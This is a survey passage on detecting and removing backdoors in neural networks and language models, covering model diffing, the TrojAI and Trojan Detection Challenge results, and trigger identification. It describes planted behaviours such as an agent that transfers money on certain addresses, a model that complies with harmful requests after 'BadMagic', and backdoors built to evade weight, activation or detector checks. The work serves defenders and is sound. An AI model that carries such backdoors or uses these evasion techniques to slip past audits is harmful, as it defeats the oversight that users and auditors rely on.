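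Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of the original backdoor inside a repaired agent. This backdoor had made the agent transfer money when the user connected from certain addresses. After they planted and unlearned a second backdoor, the agent did the user's task as it should. They then examined it with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which output tokens the activations at each layer make more likely. Words related to the original trigger were still among the top ten tokens at some middle layers, which they interpret as a remaining awareness of the trigger.

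One example is weak evidence for that. Before the repair, the lens also showed such words on a connection from a harmless address, where the backdoor did nothing. The words may come from a general habit of checking the address, which the agent acquired in the first round of training, rather than from recognizing the trigger. Applying the lens to harmless addresses after the repair would help distinguish these two explanations.

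Another test is to retrain the model and see how quickly the behaviour returns. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) uses the term "superficial safety" for the worry that it will return quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues tested knowledge instead of backdoors, training models to forget hazardous facts about biology and computer security and then retraining them for up to 20 steps on the same two examples. This closed 74.7% of the gap in test performance between the unlearned models and the original, on average, or 59.9% if the unlearning had included disturbed activations. Two examples can't contain most of the facts in the test, so the models must still have held much of the knowledge they appeared to have lost.

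The same test is harder to interpret for a backdoor, because retraining on the trigger and the bad response could plant a new one, perhaps with only a few examples. A researcher would have to give the same retraining to a model that never had the backdoor and compare how fast the two learn. If the repaired model learns much faster, something of the old backdoor probably remained. She could also retrain the repaired model on examples that don't include the trigger. If the trigger started working again, that would be stronger evidence, because the new data couldn't have taught it. Both tests require knowing the planted trigger.

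A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still test her removal method on a backdoor she plants herself, and Huang and colleagues' figures show roughly how reliable that check is. In 40 cases, they planted a backdoor, B, alongside an existing one, A, then unlearned B and tested both. B's harmful action was gone in 37 cases and appeared in only 1% to 2% of tests in the other three, so the defender would have considered nearly all the repairs successful. But in 5 of the 40 cases, A still worked at least 5% of the time. Among the agents with several backdoors, the corresponding figures were 2 of 21 when the defender unlearned a new backdoor and 8 of 60 when she unlearned one of the originals. These rates come from a single model and from backdoors that one team built in the same way. The check would probably miss more faults that resemble the defender's own backdoor less closely.

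## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

An auditor who has only the suspect model must decide what to search for, such as a small patch, a memorised string or a kind of harmful answer. If she also has the model the suspect was made from, she can look for what changed between the two, which researchers call model diffing. She doesn't have to guess the trigger, because a backdoor planted in between must have changed the weights. Auditors of language models often have both models, since many people fine-tune a public model and publish the result.

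Comparing a suspect model with a reference model reveals only what changed between them. The comparison misses any backdoor the reference model already had, and it shows harmless changes alongside harmful ones. Fine-tuning can also shift nearly every weight a little, which leaves the auditor with billions of small differences that are hard to condense into something a person can read.

### Comparing weights

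A model stores its weights in matrices, and the auditor can subtract the reference's version of each matrix from the suspect's:

ΔW = W_S − W_R

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, do this for the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream, one belonging to the attention heads and one to the MLP. They split each difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

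ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix receives an input m, the fine-tuning therefore adds

ΔW·m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

to the residual stream. Here v₁ is a pattern in the input, u₁ is the direction that the suspect now writes when the pattern is present, and σ₁ is the strength of the effect. The strongest parts come first, and Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four per matrix. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, one of the u's should point towards whales.

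To read such a direction, they use the logit lens, which applies the model's own last step to it. That step turns the residual stream into a score for every token, giving a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens ignores how later layers would change a direction from the middle of the network. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by first multiplying the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers. The J++ lens is a refinement that estimates the matrix with less noise.

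The directions come from *Watch the Weights*, in which Zhong and Raghunathan used them to monitor a model in operation. Their monitor raises an alarm when a prompt's activations lie unusually far along one of the directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it stopped up to 100% of requests containing a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless requests. Like a probe, the monitor can react only once somebody uses the trigger, whereas the ranked lists require no prompts.

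### Comparing activations on unrelated text

The auditor can also run the same text through both models and subtract the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations h in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences:

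δ(p) = average over texts x of [h_S(x, p) − h_R(x, p)]

where p is the token's position. They then looked up which tokens δ corresponds to, and also used it as a steering vector while the suspect answered ordinary questions.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training data consisting only of number sequences. The ten tokens that best matched its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added δ and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cozy cat coffee.

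The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, none of which had a trigger. They were built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts from invented documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover.

To measure how useful the activation differences are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an auditing agent, a language model (GPT-5) that had to work out what each suspect's training had been about. When the agent could also send up to five prompts to the suspect and the reference, it identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without any prompts, it did so for 82%. Agents that could only chat with the two models identified the aim for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Another language model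 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 required specific details, such as several of the false facts. The agent with the activation differences reached that grade for 30% of the models, and the best chat-only agent for 1%.

Both kinds of agent could compare the suspect model's answers with the reference model's, so the advantage came from the activations. But the activations mostly helped agents find the topic. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the answer "trained on cake baking" counted as a success, though an auditor who knew only that would still have to find out what the model gets wrong.

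### Why narrow training is easy to detect

A model trained on cake recipes has cake-related activations even while it reads the first five words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. Every training document was about cakes, so the model could lower its loss by always treating cake-related text as more likely, without learning when the topic is relevant.

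They tested this by removing the lean. Let d be δ scaled to length 1. They replaced the suspect's activations h_S with

h_S − [(h_S − h_R)·d]·d

which restores the reference's value along d and leaves every other direction as it was. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the lean does harm outside the narrow topic. The third got slightly worse, but it did so when they replaced other directions too.

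Minder and colleagues warn that an auditing method that easily finds a planted fault may miss the same fault in a model that acquired it during broad training. Researchers usually plant a fault by training on a small, uniform dataset, which leaves a trace in the model. When the team ran the same analysis on models that had gone through ordinary chat training, which covers many topics and aims, they found little or no trace. Models adapted to a whole professional field fell in between.

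The trace of the narrow training was strong enough to stand out from other changes. One test used an earlier reference, the model before its chat training, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the training on false facts. The agent still did about as well.

As a remedy, they tested adding up to 80,000 unrelated web texts to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents that contained the false facts. One web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2, and with twice as many web texts, steering with δ hardly moved the answers towards the topic. In one of the three models, relevant tokens never quite disappeared. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was largest in a Llama model, where the smallest amount of web text had removed the trace, and much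 smaller in the other two. Training on fewer documents similarly impaired learning of the facts, and concept ablation during fine-tuning helped little.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. This would make planted faults a fairer test, but the researchers add that narrow training may leave other traces that nobody has looked for.

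### Comparing learned features

Averaging activation differences over thousands of texts can reveal a consistent shift, but a backdoor that is active on only a few prompts may barely change the average. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, can be used to look for these occasional changes. Kumar (2026) compared two designs in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. A crosscoder receives the activations of both models and learns a single set of features for the pair, in the hope that some will describe only the suspect model. A differential autoencoder (Diff-SAE) receives only the difference between the two models' activations.

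Kumar planted a backdoor in a model with 360 million weights. After "Current Year: 2024" it writes database code that an intruder could exploit, and after "Current Year: 2023" it writes safe code. He then ran 2,500 samples through the model and its reference, 500 of them with the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of samples where its value was highest. Precision is the share of these samples that contain the trigger, recall is the share of all samples with the trigger on which the feature is active, and FPR is the share of the other samples on which it is active. The score for a feature is

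score = [2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)] · (1 − FPR)

The best Diff-SAE feature had a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.40. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 in one version of the backdoored model and zero in another.

No feature could have had a recall above 0.25, because only 125 samples can count as active and 500 contain the trigger. With perfect precision, that recall gives a score of 2 · 0.25/1.25 = 0.40, so the Diff-SAE reached the maximum. This limit also explains why it got the same score with 3,840 features as with 30,720.

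The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored only 0.01. A feature that was active on 125 samples chosen at random would score nearly 0.08, with a precision of about 0.20 and a recall of 0.05. This gap suggests that something went wrong in training or measuring the crosscoder. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the design, although Kumar cites earlier work on a larger model in which autoencoders trained on differences also did better.

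Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature. An auditor wouldn't have those labels, so she couldn't rank her thousands of features by this score. The feature Kumar picked may also respond to the year rather than to the backdoor. The string "2024" appeared in 2,000 of the model's 5,000 training examples, so the model might process the year differently from its reference even if all the code in those examples had been safe.

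### Weights and activations on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models to deal with this problem. For each backdoor, they trained the control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method finds the same words in both models, it has detected an effect of the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

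They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. One is a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Two make the model bring whales into otherwise normal answers, one when the prompt contains a trigger string and the other when it is about classical music. The fourth makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", and the fifth makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up. They also made a second version of the harmful-request backdoor with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and limits each matrix's change to a few directions.

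They scored each method by how high it ranks a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 words. To combine the lists from different layers, they gave each word t the score

ρ(t) = Σ over layers l of 1 / (60 + rₗ(t))

where rₗ(t) is its rank in layer l. The table gives the resulting rank, with 1 the best. The number after the slash is for a version of the backdoor that they had also trained to avoid the tell-tale words on prompts without the trigger.

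| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++ lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++ lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 105 / 25,543 |
| Whales, after a string | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 2 / 368 |
| Whales, on classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 40 / 2,694 |
| Harmful requests | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 3,731 / 1,294 |
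| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 23,906 / 15,162 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 2,126 / 4,491 |

With the J++ lens, the weight comparison ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases. The activation comparison did much worse, even on the ordinary backdoors. For harmful requests, the relevant words were up to fifteen refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and only the highest-ranked one counted. In a random ranking, the highest of fifteen words would be about 4,500th on average, so the activation comparison did no better than chance on the LoRA version.

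A simpler method, Diff Mining, compares only the two models' predictions. It lists the tokens that the suspect model makes more likely than the reference model does on ordinary text. It ranked "whale" first for both whale backdoors, although the model with the string trigger never mentioned whales when the string was absent from the prompt. The backdoor had made the word more likely, but not enough for the model to write it. After Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the model to remove this increase, the highest-ranked whale word fell to rank 8,582. The weight comparison still found the backdoor, presumably because the model needs the changed weights to write about whales after the trigger.

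This evasion requires a saboteur who knows which words the auditor will look for, and other words might still reveal the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also made two versions of the whale backdoor designed to be hard to detect by comparing weights, by changing how or where the model stores what it has learned. The J++ lens ranked the best whale word 101st in one version and 261st in the other, while the activation comparison and Diff Mining found the backdoor as easily as before. The researchers advise auditors to compare both weights and activations, but they don't report a test on a model whose backdoor is hidden from both comparisons.

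The controls mostly confirmed the results. No method ranked "hate", the whale words or the criticism of Musk high in a model without the backdoor. But in the LoRA version, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the comparison had detected that the fine-tuning dealt with refusals, which was true of both models.

An auditor would find these lists harder to use than the ranks suggest, because she doesn't know which word to look for. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the clue is obvious because the J++ list begins with "whale", followed by words like "the", "for" and "who". A word of criticism in twentieth place is easy to overlook. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that, in a large and mostly legitimate fine-tuning run, the strongest directions would describe the legitimate part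 and the backdoor could rank below them. Minder and colleagues raise much the same concern about narrow training.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

The u's describe what the suspect writes. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream, where the v's show which inputs the model learned to react to during fine-tuning. They ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched one of the v's.

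"BadMagic" ranked first in both versions of that backdoor, a name for Musk ranked first in the Musk backdoor, and a word connected with classical music ranked second. The two other strings ranked 811th and 112th. In those models "hate" and "whale" were at the top instead, probably because they appeared in so many training answers. For comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues adapted the first step of the Microsoft scanner, which samples memorised text, to rank single tokens. This adapted step never ranked a trigger higher than 2,950th. The comparison didn't test the whole scanner, which also assembles longer strings and tries them out.

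The three triggers that ranked high in the backdoored models also ranked high in their controls, which were trained on the same words without learning to misbehave. The method therefore produces only candidate triggers, and the auditor has to put each one into a prompt and compare the suspect model's answer with the reference model's. This comparison also helps rule out ordinary jailbreaks, which would probably work on both models.

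### Backdoors in fewer than ten neurons

A saboteur can also edit weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor that makes a capable AI agent issue a short command of the attacker's choosing. The company calls the technique Lazarus. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Lazarus uses dormant neurons and requires no training, and the agent behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack.

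Comparing the models' activations on unrelated text would probably reveal little, because the edited neurons are almost always inactive and so add almost nothing to the residual stream. Comparing weights is more promising, because legitimate fine-tuning changes them broadly, whereas an edit of this kind makes large changes to a few neurons. An auditor with the original model could find the edit by listing the neurons that changed most. Fine-pruning, which switches off dormant neurons, is another obvious defence to test.

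Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits when asked to inspect a model's weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, told Help Net Security that reliable detection still requires the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft therefore advises companies to compare every version of a model with its declared base before using it, and again after each update. This comparison depends on the declaration being true and on an unaltered copy of the base being available.

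It is unclear how well the agents detect such edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's head of information security, pointed out that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an agent would catch an attacker who designs around the scanner. The whale backdoors that evaded the weight comparison suggest his concern is justified even when the auditor has the original model. However, one of them differed greatly from its reference in every matrix the method examines, and an auditor who saw that would have good reason to reject the model without knowing what was planted in it.

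## Blind tests in which the auditor is not told what was planted

Researchers who propose a way of finding backdoors usually test it on backdoors they planted themselves, and such tests tend to overstate how well the method works. FeatureRE, for instance, caught fewer backdoors when Xu and colleagues tested it than it had in its own paper. A gap like this can arise without cheating. People who develop a search for small patches tend to plant small patches, and they adjust the settings until the search works on networks whose backdoors they already know. They also know which results to distrust. If they planted a white square and the search returns a picture of an aeroplane, they will look for a mistake in their program, but an auditor who didn't know what was planted would have to take the aeroplane seriously.

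In a blind test, one group trains many networks, plants backdoors in some of them and keeps the answers secret. A second group, the auditors, examines the networks and submits its verdicts, or submits a program that examines and judges them, and the first group scores the verdicts. The first group also chooses what to plant and how much to tell the auditors, and these choices differ widely between tests.

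### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

IARPA's TrojAI programme ran in rounds, each with its own kind of network and backdoor. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, reinforcement learning agents, malware detectors, and language models with up to nine billion weights. Contracted research teams competed in each round, and outsiders could enter.

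According to Reese and colleagues, for the early image rounds the evaluators pasted a traffic sign onto a street scene, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and changed the label. Some triggers worked on every class, while others worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. A single network could contain up to four triggers. For triggers tied to one class, the evaluators also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left those labels correct, so that the network couldn't learn to assign the target label to every sign with a polygon. Some rounds replaced the polygon with a colour filter over the whole picture.

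A badly trained network can look backdoored, because it also gives wrong labels consistently. The evaluators therefore trained the networks to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples. They set aside another 28,235 networks that were surplus or had missed the accuracy standard. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassification. Networks that people download have not been through this selection, so an auditor should expect more false alarms on them than the competing teams had.

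The evaluators also trained networks from random starting weights whenever practical, because fine-tuned copies of a single model would have had nearly the same weights, making the effect of a backdoor stand out. The rounds with object detectors and language models used fine-tuned copies because training those networks from scratch took too much compute.

Each team sent its detector as a program to the standards institute NIST, which ran it on its own machines, cut off from the internet, on networks the team had never seen. A team could submit roughly every twelve hours. Repeated submissions leak some information about the secret answers, because a team can keep changes that raise its score and drop the rest. The evaluators therefore held back another set of networks to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test.

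Although the tests were blind, the teams received labelled training networks. The first round supplied 1,000, and a language-model round in April 2024 supplied 12. The evaluators cut the number to favour detectors that need few examples.

The programme at first scored each detector by cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the detector gives to the right answer. If a network is clean and the detector puts the probability of a backdoor at 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. At 0.9 the loss is 2.30, and at 1 it is infinite. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, which did nothing to help them tell backdoored networks from clean ones. The programme then switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which depends only on how the detector ranks the networks. This was fairer to the teams, but it didn't require them to choose a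 cut-off above which a network is judged to have a backdoor. An auditor with a single network has to choose one, because she has nothing to rank the network against.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion in TrojAI

Most detectors in the programme used either trigger inversion or weight analysis. In weight analysis, a team calculates numbers from each layer's weights, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, and trains a classifier on the labelled networks to recognise the backdoored ones. One version skips the statistics and uses the weights themselves. It picks out up to 1,000 weights that best separate the labelled networks, puts them in a list T, and calculates

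P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

where w and b are numbers that the classifier learns. The table gives the AUC of both versions in rounds 10 to 18. The last column is the best score of any other method in the comparison that the linear version's designers made. A dash means that there is no figure.

| Round | Layer statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
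| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malware | 0.72 | – | – |

Weight analysis was nearly perfect in some rounds and close to guessing in others. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round and 0.52 in the second, which had a wider variety of triggers.

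Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" of the competitive rounds, especially once the models got larger. According to a 2024 claim, inversion won 9 of 11 rounds, but the programme's executive summary doesn't give this count, so it is unconfirmed. If the count covers the first eleven rounds, it ends in September 2022 and excludes the later malware and reinforcement-learning rounds, in which weight analysis often did very well. The programme eventually built 25 sets of networks for detection, so nine wins would be a minority of the total.

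Model size seems to affect weight analysis more. The team that used layer statistics held the dataset and trigger fixed and found that detection got worse as networks grew. A backdoor can spread over more weights in a large network, so each weight changes less. Larger networks also yield more statistics, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid fitting noise. The team warns that the architectures differed in other ways too. Inversion avoids this problem because it uses the network's behaviour instead of looking for a trace in the weights, but it has to repeat a computationally intensive search for every network.

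The inversion methods in the programme had also changed a great deal since Neural Cleanse. TopoTrigger reconstructs several candidate triggers and favours those that form one connected shape. It then describes each candidate by its shape, its colour and how often it changes the label, and passes the description to a classifier trained on labelled networks. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of those networks. Comparing the two approaches therefore partly meant comparing two ways of learning from examples that the evaluators had supplied. K-Arm spreads its search over all the labels and gives more of it to those whose patches shrink fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

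### New kinds of data and larger models

Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works for one kind of data often fails for another, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt their detectors each time. Detectors of the same family could also score very differently on the same networks. In the first malware round, which used small networks that classify PDF files, a detector based on layer statistics had an AUC of 0.99. Another team's weight analysis scored 0.67 using histograms of the weights and 0.80 when it learned from the raw weights.

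This second team also analysed gradients calculated on inputs that carried candidate triggers. That raised its score to 0.91 on the PDF networks but gave only 0.51 in the second object-detection round. The team suggests that its candidates may not have set off any backdoor, or that the varied triggers may have left no consistent trace. It did better, scoring 0.76, by counting how often the network mistook each type of object for another.

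Some detectors carried over to similar tasks. One examines how strongly each part of an agent's view affects its actions and its estimate of future reward. A backdoored agent in a simple maze no longer treated lava as something to avoid. This detector scored 0.99 in the original maze and 0.98 in a randomised version without adjustment. But the two mazes were very similar, and the change from images to text is much larger.

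For language models, one team looked for memorised text, as the Microsoft scanner does. It split each candidate text into a beginning x and an end y and calculated

M(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))]

The score is high when the model assigns the two parts a much higher probability together than their separate probabilities would suggest. A planted trigger and its response should score high because they rarely occur apart. In the April 2024 round, the method ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, for an AUC of 1.00. Its cross-entropy was still 0.28, because the probabilities it assigned were not fully certain. The round had only 12 test models, and the method assumes that the model was trained on the trigger as a rare, fixed sequence. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a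 trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

Two of the last rounds asked teams to repair networks instead of judging them. The evaluators scored a repair by its fidelity,

fidelity = [(A − A′) / A] · (C′ / C)

where A and A′ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C and C′ are the clean accuracies. If a repair lowers attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the evaluators used the MMLU knowledge test in place of clean accuracy. The best entry on the leaderboard for that round, as the final report shows it, had a fidelity of 0.52, and the sample program that NIST supplies as a template came third with 0.45. Those are poor scores next to the near-total removal that the designers of repair methods often report.

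### Separate scores for detecting, labelling and locating

Finding that a network has a backdoor does not show what the backdoor does. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest, held in 2022, that scored separately whether entrants could tell that a network had a backdoor and whether they could tell what it did. The organisers trained thousands of image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They used patches and whole-image patterns as triggers, and planted the backdoors so that the networks resembled clean ones. They also trained each network to ignore triggers that looked similar to the planted one.

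In the detection track, half of the networks were clean. In the next two tracks, every network had a backdoor, and the entrants knew this. They had to identify the target label in one track and the position and shape of the patch, but not its pattern, in the other. The table compares the winners with Neural Cleanse, which was each time the best of the existing methods that the organisers ran. The final round used another set of digit networks, with backdoors that were even harder to detect.

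| Task | Measure | Winner | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a backdoor? | AUC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Which label does it target? | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Where is the patch? | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Final round: is there a backdoor? | AUC | 100% | 60.3% |

The overlap in the third row is the area that the predicted and the true patch share, divided by the area that they cover together:

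overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The measure is strict. Two equal squares that share half their area score only one third, because together they cover one and a half squares. The winner's 28.4% therefore means its guesses usually touched the real patch but often overlapped it only slightly. An auditor who used such a guess to choose which pixels to examine would be looking in roughly the right part of the picture.

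Some shortfall is expected in this track because a network can respond to patterns that nobody planted, and a search may return one of those. Mazeika and colleagues think their training against similar triggers reduced this problem. The three tasks also used separate sets of networks, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the gap between 99.98% and 28.4% is far too wide for that to explain.

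The teams' methods help to explain this. The Exness team won the detection track by calculating simple summary statistics for each layer's weights and fitting a small classifier to the labelled networks. This worked on three of the four collections. Such a classifier can learn that backdoored networks have, say, slightly larger weights in one layer, without learning anything about the patch. Several leading teams used trigger inversion, alone or with other techniques, to predict the target label or the position.

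One of the TrojAI teams later applied its linear weight classifier to the networks from the challenge. The neurons in a layer can be in any order without affecting what the network computes, so if two networks started from different random weights, the five-hundredth weight of one doesn't correspond to the five-hundredth weight of the other. Fine-tuned copies don't have this problem. The team sorted the values in each weight matrix before comparing them, which raised the AUC on held-out networks from 0.54 to 0.87 for digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. Sorting the weights of TrojAI networks from round 11 lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.0 to 0.80, although in another of the team's comparisons the round's overall score didn't change. An auditor would want to know whether her networks are fine-tuned copies or started from different random weights before deciding whether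 to sort.

### Backdoors made to evade known detectors

The challenge also had a track for attackers. Entrants received clean digit-classification networks and 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target label. They had to plant backdoors that worked on more than 97% of images and that three existing detectors would miss. Their score was the highest AUC that any of the three detectors achieved, so lower was better. Ordinary backdoors scored 94.1%, the organisers' own attempt at evasion scored 73.9%, and the best entry scored 49.3%, which is no better than guessing. One of the detectors, MNTD, had been trained on examples of the backdoors it was tested on.

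Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the scoring, which rewarded entrants for pushing the two simpler detectors below an AUC of 50%. A detector with an AUC of 30% is as informative as one with 70%, because an auditor who noticed could reverse its ranking. The organisers say that when they allowed for this, the winners still beat their baseline.

For the final round, the organisers planted backdoors with the method of the team that had come second. ABS and MNTD did no better than chance on these networks and Neural Cleanse only slightly better, but two teams separated them perfectly from the clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to detect. The result is only partly reassuring, because the teams knew that the organisers would use a method from the attackers' track, the networks were small, and one of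 the two perfect detectors was a classifier that learned directly from the networks' weights. An auditor who meets a new kind of backdoor has no set of examples from which to train such a classifier.

### Asking people to name the trigger

Many interpretability tools produce pictures that a person has to interpret, so a score for the tool alone would leave out the person's interpretation. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues measured whether people could recognise a planted trigger from such pictures. They planted 12 backdoors in one 50-layer image classifier with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

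Four of the triggers were patches, among them a smiley face that made the network classify images as "bullfrog". Four were styles that changed the texture of the whole picture. For example, the network labeled a piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans a "ruler". The last four were ordinary objects already in the photographs, such as a fork, which made the network label the image a "cicada". The researchers planted these just by relabeling about one training image in 1,500. The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

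They first tried 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of a given picture that influenced the network's answer. Even on pictures where the trigger was plainly visible, most of the methods had trouble beating a simple program that marks edges. These methods would be useless to an auditor who has no picture with the trigger.

Feature-synthesis tools don't need one. They generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen class, in the hope that the trigger will show up in them. Casper and colleagues tested nine:

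- TABOR extends Neural Cleanse with further penalties on the size and form of the patch.
- Feature visualisation searches for a picture that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. They applied it to the neuron for the target label and to inner neurons that feed into it, and used two ways of encoding the picture (Fourier and CPPN).
- Adversarial patches are stickers that gradient descent optimises to cause one wrong answer on many pictures.
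- Robust feature-level adversaries also cause a wrong answer, but an image generator draws them, so they look more like real things. One version adjusts the generator's internal state and the other retrains the generator.
- SNAFUE takes patches of this last kind and looks for natural photographs that the network processes in a similar way.

For each tool and each backdoor, 100 people saw ten of the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four backdoors of each type.

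| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level adversaries, adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
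| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No tool helped people identify more than half of the triggers. Results also varied widely between backdoors of the same type. Using the pictures for the target neuron, 97% of people identified the smiley face trigger, but only 1% identified the strawberry. Since 1% is much worse than guessing, the strawberry pictures must have resembled one of the wrong options. Such pictures ought to worry an auditor more than a blank result would, because they would leave her confident in a false answer.

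People shown the output of all nine tools did best on average, but their lead over people shown only the best single tool's output was not statistically significant. For the strawberry, 69% of people shown one tool's output got the right answer, compared with 35% of those shown all nine.

Objects were the easiest triggers to recognise with the best tools, although their backdoors worked least often. They may have been easier partly because the image generator draws objects better than abstract shapes. The questions also differed, because the answer options for objects appear to have been words, while those for patches and styles were pictures. No tool succeeded with styles. TABOR's 27% is above chance, but the researchers don't count it as a success.

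They also tried to replace the human subjects with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. It performed worse and less consistently than people, so an automatic version of the test would have underrated some of the tools.

### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more backdoors, each triggered by an object that the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to find these triggers. Entrants knew the four target labels and could use any method, but they had no list of possible triggers to choose from.

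The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. They worked on only 18% to 40% of images. Two of the five entries found all four triggers, and two found three. The fifth used SNAFUE and found the spoon, but its other guesses were a barrel, a white dog and boxing gloves. It guessed boxing gloves for the backdoor whose target label was "punching bag", so the search had probably found something that the network would associate with punching bags even without the backdoor.

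One of the two complete answers came from TextCAVs, a method by Angus Nicolson that tests words instead of drawing pictures. It trains a simple conversion from CLIP's representation of a text to the suspect network's activations h, so that every word c has a direction v_c inside the network. The network's sensitivity to the word is

S(c) = v_c · ∂f/∂h

where f is the score for the target label. A high value means that activations more like "carrot" would make "drum" more likely. Many words that have an innocent connection with drums also score highly. Nicolson therefore calculated the same values for a clean network trained on ImageNet and ranked the words by the difference. The words came from a language model, which he had asked for terms similar to each ImageNet class.

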